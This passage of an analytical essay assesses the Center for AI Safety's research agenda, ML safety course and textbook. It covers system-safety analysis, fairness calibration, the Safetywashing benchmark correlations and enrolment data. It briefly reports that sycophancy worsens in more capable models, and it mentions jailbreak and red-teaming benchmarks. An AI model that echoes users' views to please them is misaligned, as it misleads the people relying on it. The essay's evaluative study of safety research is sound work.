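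In the course's terms, this was a failure of robustness followed by a failure of human monitoring. A better pedestrian detector might have saved the woman's life, but the car would still have relied on the same inattentive driver in the next unusual case.

Safety engineers have a method for finding such gaps in advance, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Leveson and a colleague built on her STAMP framework. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) argues for adapting STPA to AI. An analyst names the losses to prevent, maps who or what controls each part of the system, looks for control actions that would be dangerous, and works out how each could happen. For the Uber car, the analyst would include the managers above the driver in the map and list a manager not reviewing the driver as a dangerous omission.

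Hendrycks can fairly answer that the textbook covers safety culture and organizational risks, which the 2021 paper barely covered. The course is harder to defend, because a student could finish all the coding assignments without listing the hazards of a system used in a particular place by particular people.

For a general-purpose language model, though, nobody can write that list in full. Khlaaf wants developers to specify an operational design domain, the conditions in which a system is supposed to work, and to assess risk within it. She thinks the risks of general models are intractable to evaluate without one. Dobbe concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is a contradiction and that many safety-critical settings should use simpler models. This is sensible advice for a hospital, but it does little about the enormous number of people who already use general models for whatever they like.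 *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) argues that no choice about the model alone can make the system safe. Even if that is right, developers still need ways to make the model less dangerous.

### Who teaches the ethics?

Teachers of computing ethics worry instead that if technical courses leave moral questions to other courses, students may never connect those questions to their technical work. *Teaching Probabilistic Machine Learning in the Liberal Arts* (Yacoby, 2026) reports that most undergraduate courses in AI, ML, statistics and data science omit ethics. Those that include it can usually address biased metrics or data, but they leave deeper questions, such as whether anyone should use the system at all, to non-technical courses on AI and society.

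Yacoby's main example is software that helps American judges decide whom to detain before trial. A calculation shows why technical training alone is not enough. Suppose a tool labels defendants high or low risk, and after release police rearrest 60% of those labeled high risk and 20% of those labeled low risk. These rates hold in two groups of 100 people, so the tool is perfectly calibrated for both.

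| | Labelled high risk | Labelled low risk | Never rearrested | Of these, labelled high risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 60 | 40 | 56 | 24 (43%) |
| Group 2 | 20 | 80 | 72 | 8 (11%) |

People in group 1 who would stay out of trouble are about four times as likely to get the high-risk label. Whether that is unjust, and whether equal calibration makes up for it, are moral questions. The data are also flawed, because rearrests partly reflect where police patrol. Some lawyers think using such tools is unconstitutional however well they work. A student who had learned only to calibrate a model would think this one needed no more work.

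Yacoby's course at Wellesley College, a small liberal arts college, pairs each technical idea with a real case that challenges its value. Students build models for an imaginary "Intergalactic Hypothetical Hospital" and discuss how their assumptions would affect patients. Twelve of the 16 students answered a survey. All 12 agreed that the mathematics improved their understanding of the ethics, and nine agreed that the ethics improved their understanding of the mathematics. The survey had no control group and did not follow students into their jobs, so it shows that respondents valued the combination but not that they will build less harmful systems.

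CAIS's materials include plenty of ethics, but most of it is in a book for readers without technical training, while the people learning to train models get one lecture and an assignment. CAIS has therefore reproduced the division Yacoby criticizes, even though both the book and the course are its own. No course can teach everything, but CAIS could easily improve the ML course by adding the textbook's fairness section, with a coding exercise on the calculation above.

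### Safety or just a better model?

Hendrycks has also challenged his own field. If a more capable model automatically does better on a safety test, the people who work on that test may be doing ordinary ML and calling it safety. This is the capabilities externality applied to measurement. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024), which Hendrycks co-wrote, investigates which safety benchmarks have this problem.

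The researchers ran 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They put the scores on a common scale and used principal component analysis to find the single weighted combination that best captured how the models differed. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation, and each model's value on it became its capabilities score. They then used Spearman's correlation to compare the models' ranking on this score with their ranking on each safety benchmark. If five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety, the correlation is 80%.

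| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Questions on long texts, used in research on supervising stronger AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of groups in decisions | 33.2% |
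| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 28.5% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts that people wrote to defeat safeguards | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's view | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, scores on the math sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, correlate at 81.5%. Around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to general ability. Hendrycks had helped create ETHICS, which was among the most closely tied. He had also helped create ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photographs on which scores correlated at 97.9% with scores on ordinary image recognition.

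Even the choice of formula can matter, because the Brier score, a common measure of forecasting error, rewards accuracy as well as calibration. The rainy town's forecaster, who says 70% every morning, is as well calibrated as one who is 95% confident and right 95% of the time, but the first has a Brier score of 0.21 (0.7 × 0.3) and the second 0.0475 (0.95 × 0.05). Across language models, the Brier score's correlation with accuracy was 95.5%, compared with 20.1% for a measure of calibration error alone.

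Ren and colleagues propose to define AI safety, for ML research, as a set of goals that experiments can separate from general capability. This would give the discipline its own subject, though with some odd inclusions and exclusions. The definition excludes alignment with human preferences, as the usual benchmarks measure it, but includes several measures of bias, although the 2021 paper had left fairness research out of scope. It also includes only part of machine ethics, because models' knowledge of what is right improves with general capability, while their tendency to act on it apparently does not. Sycophancy got worse in more capable models, which is a good reason for some people to work on it specifically.

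The definition relies too heavily on correlation. Larger models may score better on a benchmark without scoring well enough, and a technique may improve one model's honesty without making it more capable. Researchers could check for this by holding the model fixed. The authors reply that researchers tend to stop using such controls over time, as happened in work on robustness to corrupted images, where people once controlled for capability. That is a good reason to report correlations with every new benchmark, as they recommend, but it is not enough to support their conclusion that alignment theory is "counterproductive" as a guide to ML safety research, since they tested benchmarks and not the theories. These tests also would not have detected that Uber's managers were neglecting their reviews.

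### How broad the research already is

The review of peer-reviewed papers that Tech Policy Press described is Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025). They searched two academic databases on 1 November 2023, followed citations from 11 influential papers, and narrowed 2,783 results to 383. They sorted these into eight types of risk. Noise and outliers in data formed the largest group, followed by lack of monitoring and systems with badly specified requirements. The smallest was undesirable behaviour, which includes the few papers that directly discuss existential risk. Purely philosophical papers were among the rarest.

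Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety is a natural extension of older safety practice, because work on robustness resembles reliability engineering and safe exploration resembles control theory. But a resemblance between topics does not show that anyone carried out a hazard analysis. The selection rules also favoured this conclusion. The search used variants of "safe", "robust" and "align", with no terms for fairness or bias, and the review excluded papers whose contributions were specific to one application, which is where a safety engineer would expect to find the real safety work.

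The review does show that people with very different motives already work on safety. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) seek to define the field by its aim of preventing or reducing harm from AI, instead of by its methods. They object to treating safety as a branch of engineering because that would exclude conceptual work on alignment and proposals for licensing powerful models. They also object to reserving the term for catastrophes, and quote the 2021 paper's emphasis on "long-term and long-tail risks" as an example.

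Their definition fits the textbook better than it fits the 2021 paper, and it makes AI safety both an engineering subject and an ethics subject. Some ethical questions still fall outside the definition. If a government agency used an accurate system to decide who gets housing, and nobody was worse off than before, applicants could still ask what gives the agency the right to let a machine decide and whether the agency owes them an explanation.

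## How widely are the paper, the course and the textbook used?

By CAIS's own counts, 63 people have graduated from its most intensive programme and more than 500 have taken a course based on the textbook. Both numbers are small compared with the third of ML researchers that Hendrycks hoped would work on safety. Use outside CAIS is much harder to measure. Harvard and Stanford have both taught courses on AI safety, but that doesn't show that the courses used CAIS's texts or that students were required to take them.

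### ML Safety Scholars

CAIS published the most detail about ML Safety Scholars, its 2022 summer programme. Woodside, who managed it, received over 450 applications and admitted just over 100 people, most of them undergraduates. Of those admitted, 63 graduated and 41 dropped out. The graduates came from 14 countries, and about half were from the United States.

The programme ran for ten weeks, including an optional final project. Graduates received $4,500, or $4,000 if they skipped the project, so stipends for the 63 would have cost between $252,000 and $283,500. The FTX Future Fund, the charitable arm of a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed that November, helped pay for the programme. Nine teaching assistants graded the work and held a total of 16 office hours a week. Woodside spent at least 30 hours a week on administration. At $4,000 each, stipends for 10,000 students would cost $40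 million, so a programme that paid its students was not a practical way to reach a third of the field.

Applicants had to confirm that they were available for 30 to 40 hours a week. Many thought this was an exaggeration, then found that the course did take that much time. Students found deep learning hard enough that it left less time for safety, and Woodside estimated that they spent about two weeks on the Intro to ML Safety material instead of the planned three.

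Thirteen of those who left gave personal, family or health reasons, 12 wanted to spend their time on other things, and eight found the work harder or longer than they had expected. Some gave more than one reason. Another eight left after plagiarizing. Woodside suspected 19 students of plagiarism in all, which surprised him, and he thought strict deadlines and the money had both encouraged it. The odds of dropping out were 5.5 times as high for women as for men, and he gave an 80% confidence interval of 2.6 to 12. The more usual 95% interval would run from about 1.7 to 18, so the gap was probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

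The graduates' backgrounds matter more for Hendrycks's strategy.

| Before the programme | Share of graduates |
|---|---|
| Had some contact with effective altruism or AI safety | 90% |
| Had read a book on AI safety | 66% |
| Had taken an online ML course | 48% |
| Had taken an ML or deep learning course at university | 34% |
| Had completed AGI Safety Fundamentals or a similar reading group | 29% |
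| Had used ML in a job | 26% |

When the Center for AI Safety announced the Intro to ML Safety course, it complained that most existing resources assumed readers who were unusually open to worries about existential risk. But ML Safety Scholars mostly attracted people who were already interested in safety, unsurprisingly, since Woodside advertised it on the Effective Altruism Forum, on the related site LessWrong and through effective altruism groups. Teaching ML to people who already care about safety may well be worth doing, but the program's success is not much evidence that Hendrycks's plan to get people who already know ML interested in safety would work.

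### What the graduates said

Woodside gave every graduate an anonymous survey at the end. To get the final stipend, graduates had to state on a separate, named form that they had completed the survey, and all 63 did. This design meant that nobody had to praise the programme to get paid, and that the results do not over-represent the graduates with the strongest opinions.

Forty-four of the 63 said the programme had made them think AI safety was a more important problem, and one said it had made AI safety seem less important. Sixty-two percent called the deep learning part "very useful". Most would not have taken part without the stipend, though only five gave it as their main motive. Some students finished less keen to do safety research, which Woodside reasonably counted as a useful result for people who had joined to find out whether the work suited them.

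The survey left out the 41 students who dropped out, as Woodside acknowledged. If none of them had come to think safety more important, the share who did would fall from 70% of the 63 graduates to 42% of all 104 students. If all of them had, it would rise to 82%. The dropouts probably liked the programme less on average, but many left because of illness or other commitments, so 42% is probably too low.

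No survey at the end of a summer could show whether anyone went on to do useful research. Woodside planned to survey the graduates' careers the following spring and called that "the real test". He also said he would include more counterarguments if he ran the programme again. This seems important, because students who hear mainly one side of an argument often find that side more convincing by the end.

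### The later courses

That autumn the Center for AI Safety ran a shorter virtual version of the course for people who already knew deep learning. It had one track for newcomers to AI safety and another for people who knew the arguments and wanted to start research. Participants who finished received $1,000 if they were eligible to work in the United States. People with a strong background could volunteer to lead a section, in person if their university had one, and earn about $30 an hour.

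The course ran again from 20 February to 21 April 2023, according to *Intro to ML Safety (Spring 2023)*, and a later summer run offered a $500 stipend. CAIS does not seem to have published how many people took any of these courses. Those numbers would be useful because the courses required a background in deep learning, which brought them much closer than ML Safety Scholars to the audience Hendrycks wanted. The lectures are free online, but nobody knows how many viewers did the coding assignments.

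The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #45* (2024), a review of its year, reported 240 participants in the textbook course. *AI Safety & Society Textbook* (Smith, 2025), a mailing-list message from CAIS's programme manager, put the total at over 500 by June 2025. If both figures count people in the same way, at least 260 joined in the first half of 2025. Neither figure shows how many finished. About 40% of ML Safety Scholars dropped out even though they were paid, but the textbook course requires far less time.

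The textbook course draws a broader group of people. In *AI Safety Opportunity for Politics and IR Researchers and Professionals*, Edson (2025) invited members of a European political science mailing list to the cohort that began in November 2025. Participants spend the last four weeks on a project, and AISES's *Featured Projects* lists eight that did well in the spring and summer of 2025. About half concern testing or attacking AI systems, including one on detecting when an attacker has hijacked a group of AI agents. The course requires no technical training, but these projects suggest that some participants have a lot of it. Other projects deal with China's computing capacity, how insiders at AI companies could make AI safer, and the option of not building AGI at all.

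Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) announced CAIS's newest course, a free introduction to AI safety on Coursera, in *AISN #83* on 13 October 2026. It is almost certainly the abridged version of the textbook that *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society* advertises, since that is also free, on Coursera and from CAIS. CAIS's page for the course gives no enrolment figure. Most people who enrol in free online courses never finish them, so ten thousand Coursera enrolments would not be comparable with 63 graduates who had each passed nearly all of a summer's assignments.

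CAIS also has competitors. The organizers of a newer programme, *Better Futures Fellowship*, advertise a record of 2,361 applicants and over 1,000 participants across 11 runs of various AI safety courses. That is about twice the number CAIS had reported for its textbook course by mid-2025, though the figures are the organizers' own and the courses may have been shorter. Student groups can also use material from BlueDot Impact, which took over AGI Safety Fundamentals, or write their own. When Smith told his mailing list about the free textbook, the only reply was from Nathan Lambert, who recommended his own free book on training models from human feedback.

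### The paper as a research agenda

Hendrycks and his co-authors wrote the 2021 paper for researchers, so enrolment is the wrong measure of its use. The Center for AI Safety has continued to use the paper's categories. In 2024 it offered $250,000 in prizes for new safety benchmarks in robustness, monitoring, alignment and "safety applications", and 120 researchers registered. The first three names come from the paper.

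CAIS also lends researchers computing power. By the end of 2024, about 350 people had used its cluster, producing 109 papers, which others had cited over 4,000 times. Those citations do not measure how often researchers cite the agenda itself. A count for the agenda would also be hard to interpret, because researchers often cite a broad list of problems in their first paragraph to justify work they would have done regardless.

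The cluster is better evidence of influence, because some of this research would have been too expensive without it. But it only shows what researchers will do when CAIS pays for the computing, and the scale is still modest. The cluster supported 77 new papers in 2024, and a CAIS workshop that December at NeurIPS, which accepts thousands of papers a year, accepted 34 of 51 submissions.

The American and British AI safety institutes used HarmBench, CAIS's standard set of tests for automated red teaming, when they examined Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. This is more impressive than adoption that CAIS controlled, because government testers have no reason to use a benchmark out of loyalty to its makers.

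### What universities assign

CAIS designed Intro to ML Safety partly so that universities could teach it, and it offers slides to teachers who want to use the textbook. It publishes figures on people in its own courses, but not on how many universities have adopted Intro to ML Safety or the textbook, so individual syllabuses are the next best evidence.

The computer scientist Boaz Barak has endorsed the textbook, but he does not list it among the readings for his graduate course on AI safety at Harvard (Barak 2025, *CS 2881R*). He does not list the 2021 paper or Intro to ML Safety either, though his course covers several of the same subjects, including attacks on models, deception and the relation between capabilities and safety. He lists no readings for several weeks, so he may have used one of the three then.

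Barak does assign *Representation Engineering*, a paper Hendrycks co-wrote on reading and steering a model's internal states. Nicholas Carlini, who co-wrote the 2021 agenda, gave a guest lecture on attacks and security. CAIS's people and research therefore reached Harvard even if its teaching materials did not. One likely reason is that specialists who teach graduate students prefer to assign recent papers, which are more current than any textbook. Barak's students praised him for choosing very new ones, some published the same week.

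Harvard (2025) surveyed the course's 65 students, and those who rated it gave it an average of 4.43 out of 5, compared with a department average of 3.99. One student who was already interested in algorithmic bias and data privacy found that the course clarified how technical research relates to them. Another, who was not especially worried about AI, enjoyed the course but did not plan to change research interests. A third complained that it treated "current industry work on AI safety as gospel". Barak also works at OpenAI, which he disclosed in the syllabus as a potential conflict of interest.

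Several students wanted more technical lectures, problem sets or practical work. The coding assignments in CAIS's Intro to ML Safety already provide some of this, though they would need updating for language models. If CAIS wants universities to use its course, up-to-date exercises would probably help more than another set of lectures, because good assignments take a long time to write and busy teachers will gladly borrow them.

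Stanford's CS120 also overlaps with CAIS's subjects. Stanford (2024) scheduled classes on robustness, interpretability, human preferences and the supervision of advanced AI, and guest lectures on AI ethics and technical governance. The course distinguished problems in a model from "systemic" ones, as the 2021 agenda does, but that distinction is common and therefore a weak sign of influence. The readings were mainly research papers, and the schedule left those for several classes undecided. The schedule is evidence that Stanford taught the subject, but it does not establish whether the course used CAIS's texts.

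The French AI Safety Atlas, another textbook, reports about 150 university students a year. That is fewer people than CAIS taught with its own textbook in 2024, but it shows how many students encounter the material as part of a university education, which CAIS's figures do not. Some of these students have not yet decided that AI safety is worth five hours a week, whereas applicants to a CAIS course usually have.

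### Is safety a required subject?

If machine learning had the safety culture of bridge engineering, people would have to study how models fail before they could qualify to build them, and degree requirements would be one of the clearest signs of that culture.

In Harvard's survey, 22 students gave "elective" as a reason for enrolling and 14 gave "concentration or department requirement" (a concentration is Harvard's term for a major). Students could choose more than one reason. The 14 were probably using the course to meet a requirement that many other courses could have met. Their answers show that AI safety can count towards a Harvard degree, which is a form of acceptance, but not that Harvard requires anyone to study it.

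National and international curriculum guidelines would not show how widely these materials are used either. CS2023, the main one for computer science, is advice from three professional societies, and a department can follow it closely, loosely or not at all. Guidelines also tend to list topics, and a topic such as "robustness" or "societal impact" might get a whole unit at one university and ten minutes at another.

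A proper count would require reading each department's degree rules, checking what its required courses contain, and separating safety in the 2021 paper's sense from ethics and general software testing. CAIS's figures are not based on such a count. Counting university courses with "AI safety" in the title would not be enough, because it would include electives with a dozen students and miss an ordinary ML course in which every student spends a week attacking their own models.

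Neither Hendrycks nor CAIS seems to have asked universities to make the subject compulsory, so it would be unfair to count the lack of a requirement as a failure by their own standards. But a week on safety in a required ML course might suit their aims better than another elective. It would reach students who would never have applied to ML Safety Scholars, including the one in Barak's class who liked the course and went back to other research. Most of these students would also go back to other research, but they would at least know how to test what they build.
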